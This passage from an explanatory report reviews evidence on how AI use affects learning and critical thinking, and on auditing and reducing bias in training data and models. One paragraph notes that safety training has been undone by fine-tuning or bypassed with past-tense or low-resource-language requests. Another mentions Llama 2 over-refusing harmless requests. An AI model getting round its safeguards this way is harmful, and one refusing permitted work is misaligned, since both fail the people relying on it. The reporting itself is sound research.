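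The difference in tasks is a likely reason why these students gained while the people doing fractions lost. People get better at fractions by doing them, and an AI that supplies the answers removes that practice. Learning how gene editing works takes a good explanation, and the students in this experiment used ChatGPT most often to explain concepts. Those with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. They also knew that a test was coming, and each right answer on it earned them a lottery ticket.

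Contractor and Reyes read the chats of the students who used ChatGPT, with help from another model, and sorted the students by how they had used it. About half had used ChatGPT to support their own work, and about a third had mostly let it do the work.

| Gain over students without AI, in standard deviations | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
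| AI supported the student's work | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| AI did the work | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

The essay scores in the second row clearly show performance without learning. These students handed in much better essays while they had AI, but a week later the advantage was gone. It is less clear that the first group learned more, because neither group taken separately had a statistically significant gain a week later, and because the students again chose how to use the AI. Even those who let the AI do the work showed no sign of having learned less than students without it.

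The laboratory may have made AI look better than it would in ordinary coursework. Students were free to finish early, but both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, probably because they had little else to do. Contractor and Reyes point out that outside the laboratory many students use AI to save time, which could reduce learning overall. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained.

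Together, the experiments don't support the claim that AI generally harms learning. Contractor and Reyes collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Many of these experiments used tutors built for teaching, so the average is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. Losses often occurred when the AI could do the practice for the learner. In one study Contractor and Reyes mention, software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it.

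### What brain recordings can add

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is one of the most widely reported studies on this subject and one of the smallest. Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, and recorded their brains' electrical activity through sensors on the scalp (EEG). The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions while writing. Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible long-term harm from this "cognitive debt".

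*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* lists the study among earlier work limited by small samples. The more basic problem is that the recordings measure brain activity during the task, which doesn't show whether people could still do the work themselves. One would expect a person's brain to do less while ChatGPT writes part of the essay, just as Ruth thinks less about a reference that takes her two minutes. In a fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, but only 18 of the 54 participants took part, split between two groups, which is too few to establish a lasting effect.

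### Nobody has yet tested for a lost skill

None of these experiments tested whether using AI makes people lose a skill. Such a test would have to start with people who are already good at a task and give a random half of them an assistant for months. The people doing fractions had AI for about ten minutes and were tested immediately afterward. Contractor and Reyes waited a week before testing. Among the experiments they compare with their own, they cite only two that measured retention, one after a day and one after a week. In both, people who had used AI remembered more.

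The closest thing to evidence that using AI erodes a skill comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite a study suggesting that doctors who examine the bowel with a camera became worse at diagnosis without AI after working with it regularly. These doctors had the skill before they used AI, but the study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the decline.

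## Surveys and records: thinking in ordinary use

Most of the experiments on unaided performance gave people AI for less than an hour. Surveys and records cover months or years of ordinary use at work, in homework and in hospitals. But nobody randomly assigned the people studied to work with or without AI for that time, so it is harder to tell what the AI caused.

### When workers say they think critically

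*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, people said whether they had done any critical thinking. They also used five-point scales to rate their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, their own ability to do it without AI, and their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

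They reported thinking critically in 555 of the examples (59%). Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Halving the odds lowers a 60% chance to about 43%. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output, though the statistical evidence for these two links is weaker.

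Participants could count many things as critical thinking. One teacher's example was noticing that an AI picture about hand-washing had no soap dispensers and asking for a new picture. More than a third described checking the AI's output against outside sources, which is closer to what critical thinking usually means.

Most people also said AI reduced the effort of thinking. The share of examples in which they reported less effort ranged from 79% for understanding and organising ideas to 55% for evaluating them. In 16% of examples, evaluation took more effort than it would have without AI. Lee and colleagues point out that less effort could mean that people thought less, or that they thought just as much with the AI's help.

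Most of the reasons people gave for not thinking critically had little to do with ability. Of the 319 respondents, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 thought the task was trivial and 44 had no time. One salesperson used AI to save time because they had a daily quota to meet. The survey didn't test skills, so we can't know whether any of these people had lost one. It also didn't record whether the AI's answers were right, so we can't separate sensible delegation from overreliance.

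### Gerlich's score is a self-rating

In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that those who used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores. Later accounts differ on what the scores measured. Bengio and colleagues call the measure a self-assessment, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* refers to "critical-thinking performance", and Jolakoski and colleagues write "self-reported or measured".

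The confusion comes from the paper itself, which says that the questionnaire included items from the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people work through everyday scenarios. But in the full questionnaire, printed in the appendix, all eight critical thinking questions ask people to describe themselves, such as how often they compare information from multiple sources or how confident they are that they can recognise fake news. None of the questions has a right answer, so the outcome was a self-rating, as Bengio and colleagues correctly describe it.

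Ruth could give herself top marks on all eight questions and still miss that the letter about Anna leaves out the autumn delivery. Half of the questions also mention AI, such as one about whether people question the assumptions behind AI tools' answers. Someone who uses AI to save time will probably score low on these, so the correlation exists partly because both measures describe the same habit. It is weak evidence of how well that person reasons without AI.

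Gerlich's tables also have problems. One gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49, and the next gives it as −0.68. The table that Gerlich describes as showing the effect of AI use on critical thinking lists only education, gender, occupation and age. In *Correction*, Gerlich (2025) replaced a second table because it had duplicated that one. The replacement covers a different outcome, how often people do things that need deep concentration, yet its main figures for education still match those in the duplicated table.

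Even if the correlation is real, it may exist because people who think less critically use AI more. Gerlich reports that cognitive offloading accounts for part of the link, but people answered all the questions in a single survey, so that analysis also can't show whether AI use or weaker critical thinking came first.

Age or education could also produce both heavier AI use and lower critical thinking scores. More educated participants used AI less and rated their critical thinking higher. Education explains only a little by itself, since holding it constant would shrink the first correlation from −0.49 to about −0.42. Age may matter more. The youngest participants used AI the most and had the lowest scores, and the regression meant to account for people's backgrounds lists education as a predictor but not age. The sample was also unusual because nearly half of the participants had doctorates.

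In interviews with 50 of the participants, several said they felt they were losing the ability to think things through. In FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, Sina Rismanchian, a researcher who studies students' use of AI, says that after several months of having ChatGPT polish his English, he felt he could no longer write, and he stopped using it for that. These impressions are worth taking seriously, but people are poor judges of how AI affects them. In the moving-dots experiment, participants didn't notice a bias they had picked up within half an hour.

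Few surveys also test people's reasoning, and those that do are small. For *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people seven reasoning problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. Those who said AI had reduced their patience with hard problems tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.36), but with so few people this could easily be chance. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covered 584 empirical studies, but only 21 were about AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The review looked only for harms, so it can't show how they compare with any benefits.

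### Ten years of maths problems

Records of people's behaviour avoid the weaknesses of self-reports. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year, to compare word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems were much harder to hand to a chatbot because they require reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. Changes other than chatbot use, such as in the students' general ability or the platform, should have affected both kinds of problem.

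The main data cover 3.2 million practice attempts between 2015 and 2025. The researchers also used records from a placement test used to decide which maths course a student can take at college. Only some students sat it under supervision. The table shows how word problems changed relative to graph problems over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release.

| Setting | Time per problem | Odds of a correct answer |
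| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice, fifth grade | No detectable change | – |
| Practice, middle school | −9% | – |
| Practice, high school | −31% | – |
| Practice, college | −27% | – |
| Placement test, unsupervised | −12% | +85% |
| Placement test, supervised | No detectable change | −25% |

Under supervision, when students couldn't use AI, the drop in time disappeared, so they hadn't simply become faster at word problems. The drop in correct answers appeared only in this setting. The researchers infer that students had let AI do their practice and so learned less from it.

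The 25% is a fall in the odds of a right answer, not in the share of answers that are right. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a student who gets 80% right has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting these by 25% gives 3 to 1, or 75% right. FutureEd reports a fall from about 80% to about 60% and treats it as the same finding, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%. The paper's estimate is better because it compares the same questions over time and subtracts the change on graph problems.

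The result is also imprecise. It is based on 6,698 answers to questions the platform assigned at random, and the margin of error runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The evidence that students spent less time is much stronger than the evidence that they learned less.

The researchers argue that only AI use can explain why results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. The rise is good evidence that students used AI in unsupervised tests, but the fall in supervised results could have another cause. If students had become worse readers for some unrelated reason, results would have fallen more on word problems than on graph problems, and AI use would have hidden the loss in unsupervised tests. The records don't show who used AI, and the practice data and the placement data come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their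 practice did badly later.

If the researchers are right, these students mostly failed to learn a skill rather than lost one they had. The result fits the Turkish experiment, in which pupils who practised with plain GPT-4 did worse on a later exam. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the gains Contractor and Reyes found, because their students spent about as long on the task with AI as without it, whereas college students' time on word problems in ALEKS fell by more than a quarter. AI may help students who put in the same hours and harm those who use it to finish early.

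### Doctors who went back to working without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) come closer to testing whether people lose a skill. They studied doctors who perform colonoscopies (bowel examinations with a camera) and asked whether regularly using AI that points out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, changes how well the doctors find them without it.

Researchers reviewed the records of four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. According to The Hospitalist, the centres randomly assigned each examination from then on to be done with or without AI. The researchers compared more than 1,400 examinations done without AI, some from before the introduction and some from after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

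In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI "had dropped by 6%" after three months. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the drop was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The original detection rate was 28.4%, so it fell by 21% of its value, which Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) rounds to 20%. Anyone who reads the report's 6% as a proportional drop will think the rate fell only to 26.7%, and will put the decline at less than a third of its actual size.

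Random assignment rules out the possibility that doctors kept the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas. But the study included no centres that never got AI, so another change around the end of 2021 could still have lowered the rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

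*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists more specific objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they were likely to have. The study included only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, although one would expect both to fall if doctors had become worse at spotting growths.

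The decline was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers, who took it as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that has had an unusually good few months will tend to fall back afterwards, but this wouldn't explain why the average across all four centres fell.

Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have grown used to the system pointing out suspicious spots, and so looked less carefully when it was off. A reminder might fix that, while a lost skill would take retraining.

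### Calculators, older people and autopilots

Older technologies caused similar worries, and some of the evidence on them is reassuring. In some classroom studies, calculators improved students' mathematical skills. These studies compared groups of students, so they are better evidence about cause and effect than any survey. But a chatbot can take over more than arithmetic, so the findings apply best to people who use one for a routine part of a task and do the reasoning themselves.

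*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a pooled analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This counts against the idea that relying on devices generally impairs cognition. But people whose memory is already failing find new devices harder to use, which would produce the same link even if technology protected nobody. Gerlich's correlation is open to the same kind of doubt. The analysis also covered technology in general and measured an outcome closer to dementia than to critical thinking, so it is weak evidence about whether a healthy 40-year-old who uses a chatbot all day will get worse at judging arguments.

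Evidence on satellite navigation and cockpit automation is less comforting. People who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and their memory declined faster over three years. Pilots who flew with automation mostly kept their manual skills but got worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had gone wrong and deciding what to do next. Flying is probably the closest parallel to office work with an AI, since the automation does the routine work and the person has to step in when it fails. But pilots' skills are specific to flying, so these studies can't show whether a person's general ability to weigh evidence declines.

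### Comparing the records with the experiments

People check AI output less when they trust the AI, according to both the surveys and the experiments. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they had a favourable view of AI or if correcting took extra effort. This result matches what Lee and colleagues' participants said about themselves, and it is much better evidence because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong.

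There is also reasonable agreement that students learn less when AI does their practice. The evidence that this is causal comes from the Turkish experiment, and the ALEKS records suggest that the same happens among many students whom nobody had asked to use AI.

There is little evidence to compare on the loss of existing skills. Bengio and colleagues write that AI use "may negatively impact" critical thinking and memory, and they describe two studies in support, the colonoscopy study and Gerlich's survey. The colonoscopy study measured how often doctors spotted growths on a screen, which is a narrower skill than critical thinking, and Gerlich's survey didn't test anyone, so the evidence supports little more than "may." Bengio and colleagues call this research nascent and say that more studies are needed.

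Only longer studies could show whether a decline keeps growing, levels off or reverses once people work alone again. Hospitals could run such a study without withholding AI from anyone for long. They could introduce it at randomly chosen centres first, keep recording examinations done without AI at every centre, and later switch it off for a few weeks at some centres. If detection recovered within days, the doctors had probably stopped looking as hard, but if recovery took months of practice, they had probably lost some skill.

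Critical thinking is harder to track this way because no workplace routinely records how well its staff weigh evidence. Researchers would have to give the same people new problems every few months, with and without AI, and reward careful answers so that a lack of effort isn't mistaken for a lack of ability. They would also need to know how each person had used AI between tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have limited access to such data.

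## Tests of remedies applied to the data and the model

Developers can try to remove a bias by changing the training data, changing how the model learns from it, or correcting the finished model's output. To change the data sensibly, they first have to find out what is in it.

### How to audit a dataset

Suppose a developer has collected 400,000 reference letters and wants to know whether they treat men and women alike. An auditor first has to define the groups and the standard for comparing them. Here the groups are the people the letters call "he" and the people they call "she", and the standard is that men and women who did the same job should get credit for leadership equally often.

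The auditor then draws 500 letters about men and 500 about women at random. Sampling each group separately matters most when a group is small. If 1% of the letters were about wheelchair users, a simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten of those letters.

A program can count the word "leader", but a letter saying that Tom ran the spring delivery also credits him with leadership, so people have to read the letters. To check the labels, two readers label the same 200 letters. Suppose each finds leadership in a quarter of them and they agree on 90%. Two people who picked a quarter of the letters at random would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is how far the readers got from chance towards perfect agreement:

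(0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.73

Many researchers would accept this. If the figure were much lower, the auditor would have to write clearer instructions and start the labelling again.

Suppose the readers find leadership in 150 of the men's letters (30%) and 100 of the women's (20%). The gap is 10 percentage points, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. The standard error of the gap is

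√(0.3 · 0.7/500 + 0.2 · 0.8/500) ≈ 0.027

and 1.96 times this gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way. The true gap is therefore probably between 5 and 15 points. With only 100 letters per group, the margin would be 12 points, and the auditor couldn't rule out that there was no gap at all.

The auditor also has to check people's jobs, because the same totals could arise like this:

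| Letters that mention leadership | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisors | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Other staff | 30 of 300 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Everyone | 150 of 500 (30%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

These letters are unbiased by the chosen reference, since they describe men and women in the same job alike. The whole gap arises because men were more likely to be supervisors. A model could still learn from the letters to associate men with leadership, so an auditor who had chosen equal overall rates as the reference would call them skewed.

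An audit that puts some people in the wrong group usually underestimates the gap between groups. If it misplaced 10% of the people in each of two equal-sized groups, a true gap of 10 points would look like 8. This is a serious problem in image datasets, because the labels mostly record what annotators perceived. Dehdashtian and colleagues add that earlier work recorded gender as one of only two values, so an audit based on such labels can't detect how a dataset treats anyone else.

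Now suppose that the gap remains among people with the same job, and that 200 of the 1,000 letters come from one website that sells templates. Its letters mention leadership for 70 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. Without that site, the figure is 80 of 400 (20%) for both men and women, so the site accounts for the entire gap.

It still isn't certain that the site's letters affect the model. To find out, the developer would train one model with those letters and one without, then compare their drafts. A third model, trained with the same number of randomly chosen letters removed instead, would show how much of any change comes from having less data. Chance differences between training runs can be large, so the developer should train each version several times.

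Auditors seldom retrain large models because it costs too much. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, called data attribution, to estimate which training examples caused a behaviour. But Biderman and colleagues warn that these methods measure different things. Some estimate what would happen if developers reshuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how much each example influenced one particular model. The results can differ because examples that come late in training influence a model more.

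### What dataset makers write down

An auditor could skip some of this work if dataset makers described their data properly. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what it should not be used for.

Makers of popular datasets often document them. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a description with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of the datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, where readers would expect warnings about bias, had the least text.

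A filled-in section can also be wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of them, and the error rate for licences was above 50%. It is easier to record a dataset's licence than to record whose views it contains, so documentation about bias is unlikely to be more reliable.

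### An audit that changed LAION

LAION took its datasets offline after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion links to images, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The audits by Birhane and colleagues had not led it to do so. In August 2024 LAION released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers. A stricter edition also leaves out other sexual content.

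The audit worked because it had a clear standard. The images are illegal, and child-protection organisations keep digital fingerprints of known ones, so LAION could find matches without anyone judging each picture. No such list exists for stereotypes. Removing about 2,000 links from more than 5 billion can't have noticeably changed how often the pictures of engineers show women. The new version also didn't change models that developers had already trained on the old one.

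### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will set rules for the training data of "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Under *Article 10*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, developers must look for biases in the data that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures against the biases they find. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used. The article gives special weight to feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

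None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their developers later change the design significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

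One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to tell developers how to comply are unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until they finish the others, developers have to decide for themselves what "sufficiently representative" means.

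The amendment also helps auditors. To check whether a system treats ethnic or religious groups equally, a developer has to know who belongs to them, but European data-protection law restricts the use of such information. The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use it to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. The amendment extends this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, but doesn't require anyone to check for bias. Anyone who uses this information must protect it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

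Ruth's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, since its developer sells it for general use. But the developer of the model behind it must publish a summary of the model's training content. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for these summaries, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which it describes as a "common minimal baseline". According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The 2026 amendment did not change these dates.

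The summary is meant mainly to help people enforce their rights, including copyright. An auditor might learn from it that a model's training text included a site with letter templates, but would still need to read the letters to see how they describe women.

### Three limits of audits

Closed datasets are the most obvious obstacle. Outsiders can audit LAION and Common Crawl, but not the data a company used to train its latest assistant or the ratings it used for preference tuning.

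Even with full access, people can read only a tiny part of a modern corpus, so auditors rely on software. Counting words takes the least effort. Trhlik and colleagues found that words for men made up 2.07% of the 100-million-word corpus they used to train small models, and words for women 1.03%. In a reconstruction of the training text for BERT, an older model, the figures were 1.83% and 1.30%. These counts show that men come up more often, but not how the text describes them. Software that classifies text by meaning also makes mistakes, as the hate-speech detector did with LAION's captions.

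The last limit is that people disagree about the target, as with the pictures of engineers, but agreeing on one wouldn't solve the problem. Biderman and colleagues imagine a developer who wants the share of women in generated images of each profession to match US labour statistics. They know of no training method that achieves this. Matching women's share of the training images to the target isn't enough. A developer could try several shares to see which one works, but might have to repeat the search for every profession and every way of wording the prompt.

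### Filtering and rebalancing

Trhlik and colleagues carried out a small-scale version of the last step of an audit. They used software that labelled 3.39% of the sentences in their corpus as toxic or hateful. They then trained models on several altered versions of the corpus, including controls, and measured the models' stereotypes with the sentence-pair benchmarks CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

| Change to the training text | Stereotype score | Language skill |
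| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a gender-swapped copy of each gendered sentence | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, then close to normal |
| Duplicate as many random sentences | Slightly lower | Same loss as above |
| Have a language model rewrite toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Delete toxic sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly lower |
| Delete as many non-toxic sentences | Fell less than with toxic ones deleted | Same loss as above |
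| Have a model swap references to gender and race at random | Lower than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly higher |

The controls make these results convincing. Deleting harmless sentences reduced the model's skill as much as deleting toxic ones but didn't lower its stereotype score as much, so the toxic sentences must have contributed to the bias. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that rewriting helped less because the model used for it, Llama 3.3, added its own biases to the text.

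Random swapping did best on both measures. It changes more than one attribute and produces more varied sentences than copying does. An earlier study found much the same with a larger model, and Trhlik and colleagues reproduced its result with about 800 times less computing. They also repeated the training on gender-swapped text with four random seeds and got similar results each time.

Sentence-pair scores can miss some of a remedy's harms. A filter that tends to flag mentions of transgender people, like one in Stranisci and colleagues' audit, might lower a model's stereotype score while removing much of what transgender people have written about themselves. Swapping can also make true sentences false. Changing a king into a woman in a copy of a biography may weaken a stereotype, but it also teaches the model something false about history.

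All of these were small models that fill in blanks. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using them to find promising methods and then testing those methods on larger models. That advice seems right, since removing Reddit data and filtering for quality had small or mixed effects in the experiments with larger models.

Developers can also limit a feedback loop by keeping enough human writing in the data. Under Taori and Hashimoto's bound, if people produce half of each new batch, the model's bias drifts by at most twice the error of a single round. This is a theoretical limit, not a measured gain. To use this remedy, developers also need to know which new text people wrote without help from a model, which gets harder as more people write the way Ruth now does.

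### Training a model to keep minority answers

Clean data doesn't stop preference tuning from turning a small majority of raters into near-unanimity. Soft preference learning, the remedy proposed by Slocum and colleagues, separates two jobs that the number β does in ordinary tuning. In the new method, β controls only how closely the model follows the reference model, and a second number, α, controls how varied its answers are. If a share p of raters prefer answer y, the ideal model satisfies

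π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

Ordinary tuning is the case in which α equals β. In the earlier example, 55% of raters preferred the warmer draft for letters about a woman, and 45% did for letters about a man. The table shows how often the tuned model would produce the warmer draft if β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns both drafts equal probability.

| α | Letters about women | Letters about men | Gap |
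| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

When α is 1, the model matches the raters' split, including their own 10-point gap, so this remedy removes the amplification but not the original bias.

With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the first factor of the formula raises the reference model's odds to the power 0.1, which makes likely and unlikely answers count almost equally. This weakens any stereotype the model learned in pretraining, but also its tendency to produce good English. Slocum and colleagues found that quality falls when α gets large, and they recommend a value between the one that gives ordinary tuning and the one that matches the raters perfectly.

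The researchers tested soft preference learning on Mistral-7B, an open model, against the usual way of getting more varied answers, raising the temperature when the model is in use. Soft preference learning gave the better trade-off in all nine combinations of a quality measure and a variety measure. It also beat three more refined sampling methods in six of the nine. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the ordinary model's stories about a doctor broke down into stray symbols and fragments of code. Soft preference learning never produced mostly nonsense, even at extreme settings.

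Varied answers helped on hard maths problems when the model could try many times. With 128 attempts at the hardest school-level problems, soft preference learning did 10% better than ordinary tuning. Ordinary tuning did best on easy and medium problems, because the most likely answer to those is usually right. Soft preference learning also made the model's stated probabilities more realistic on multiple-choice tests, without making its answers less accurate.

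These main experiments measured variety, accuracy and calibration, but not whether the model treated groups more equally. A model that gives fictional doctors more varied names may still make most of the surgeons men.

Fine-tuning on enough human answers, as Skobelev and colleagues did, can also restore variety, with no change to the training method. Their proof puts a limit on the difference that remains. If C is the chance that two answers to the same question match, then

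|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL

where KL is the divergence of the model's probabilities from people's. A divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the difference to 10 percentage points. The cost is collecting the answers, and choosing whose to collect. A model that has learned to answer like a population will reproduce that population's prejudices as well as its variety.

### The words OpenAI added to prompts

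Changing a model's inputs or outputs is quicker than changing the model itself. In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly produced images of white men when users asked for a CEO. According to Biderman and colleagues, OpenAI fixed this by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. Some users discovered this by asking for a person holding a sign without specifying its text, because the added words sometimes appeared on the sign.

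OpenAI reported that after the patch, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. But the model still had the same associations, and without the added words it would have produced the same kinds of pictures as before.

Remedies can also go wrong when developers apply them without regard to context. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini assistant from generating pictures of people after it drew German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense.

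### Does fixing a model after training work?

Biderman and colleagues see the DALL-E 2 patch as typical of a habit they call "fix it in post", after the film-making practice of leaving problems to be corrected once shooting is over. They argue that developers should instead ask why a model came to behave badly, and learn to predict and prevent such behaviour during training. Their other example is Google Photos, which labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Google tried for years to find a better fix, then switched off the recognition of primates.

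Their evidence that such fixes are fragile comes mostly from safety training, which teaches assistants to refuse harmful requests. They cite studies in which researchers undid this training by fine-tuning a model on harmless data, or bypassed it by writing requests in the past tense or in a language with little training data. They also cite work suggesting that biased associations learned in pretraining survive later tuning, which agrees with OLMo 2's stereotype scores.

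The best evidence that remedies work comes from comparing the same model before and after post-training. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it reported how often each version produced toxic text in response to prompts about minority groups. For the largest model, the rate fell from 24.6% before post-training to 0.01% afterwards. A program judged what was toxic, and a model can score well by refusing to answer, which Llama 2 also did more often with harmless requests that sounded risky. Still, a drop that large benefits people who would otherwise have read the insults.

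Post-training has done less to reduce stereotypes. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that their tuned model produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. On two tests of stereotypes, including CrowS-Pairs, the tuned model was no better than GPT-3. Similarly, Hofmann and colleagues found that covert racism persists after post-training.

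Methods designed specifically to remove stereotypes have done better than Ouyang and colleagues' method, which wasn't designed for that. Trhlik and colleagues tried six of them on models that had already been trained. One finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that distinguishes words for men from words for women, and subtracts it. This lowered gender bias in all three models tested. A related method worked for gender, but its version for race didn't lower the overall score and made the models less accurate. The method that reduced bias the most also reduced accuracy the most. Trhlik and colleagues nevertheless prefer to change the data, because earlier researchers had found that after such corrections, the bias often remains but simple tests no longer detect it.

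Fixes after training can still work, even though Biderman and colleagues are right about the cause. If a fix stops Ruth's assistant from describing men and women differently in every letter she asks for, her workers are unaffected by any association that remains inside the model. But developers test a fix on the cases they thought of. Raters can easily recognise an insult in a single answer and penalise it whenever it appears. A rater who sees one letter about Anna can't tell that letters about men mention leadership more often. This difference may be why post-training has reduced toxic output far more than stereotypes.

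Developers also can't wait for the science that Biderman and colleagues want, and those researchers acknowledge that short-term fixes are often necessary. Someone who finds a bias in a released model can patch it within days, but better data will only help the next model.

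## Tests of remedies applied to users and products

Developers can't remove every bias and error from a model, so other remedies are meant to change how people use it. Some add steps to the product, such as questions the user has to answer before getting a draft. Others train or warn the user.

These remedies can have three aims: to keep people from taking on a model's bias, to help them catch its mistakes, or to protect their ability to work without it. A remedy can achieve one and fail at the others. If Ruth's assistant made her confirm every fact in a draft, she would sign fewer false statements but still miss the omission in the letter about Anna. She might also become excellent at checking drafts but lose the ability to write a reference from the notes herself.

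### Planning before the draft

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested an interface that makes people plan before the AI writes anything. The researchers, all at Microsoft, had 297 American workers write two short briefs with an assistant based on GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work at a client company.

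For the first brief, about half of the participants used the "metacognitive scaffold" (metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking). After typing a request, they answered questions in a panel about what message they wanted to convey, who would read it, what the reader should do and how much the brief should cover. A second panel then offered choices of analysis, structure and points to consider. The assistant produced a draft only after these steps, and participants could revise it by chatting or by hand. Everyone wrote the second brief with the ordinary assistant.

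| | First brief, with scaffold | First brief, without | Second brief, scaffold used earlier | Second brief, scaffold never used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time taken | 28 minutes | 16 minutes | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Mental load, from 1 to 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Named the topic three days later | 65% | 46% | 54% | 38% |

The scaffold improved the first brief by about 0.3 standard deviations and the second by about 0.2, as scored by another model that saw the text without formatting. People who rated a sample of 107 briefs found larger improvements, but they saw the formatting, and the scaffolded briefs had more headings. Participants who had used the scaffold also gave the assistant clearer goals and better-organised instructions the second time.

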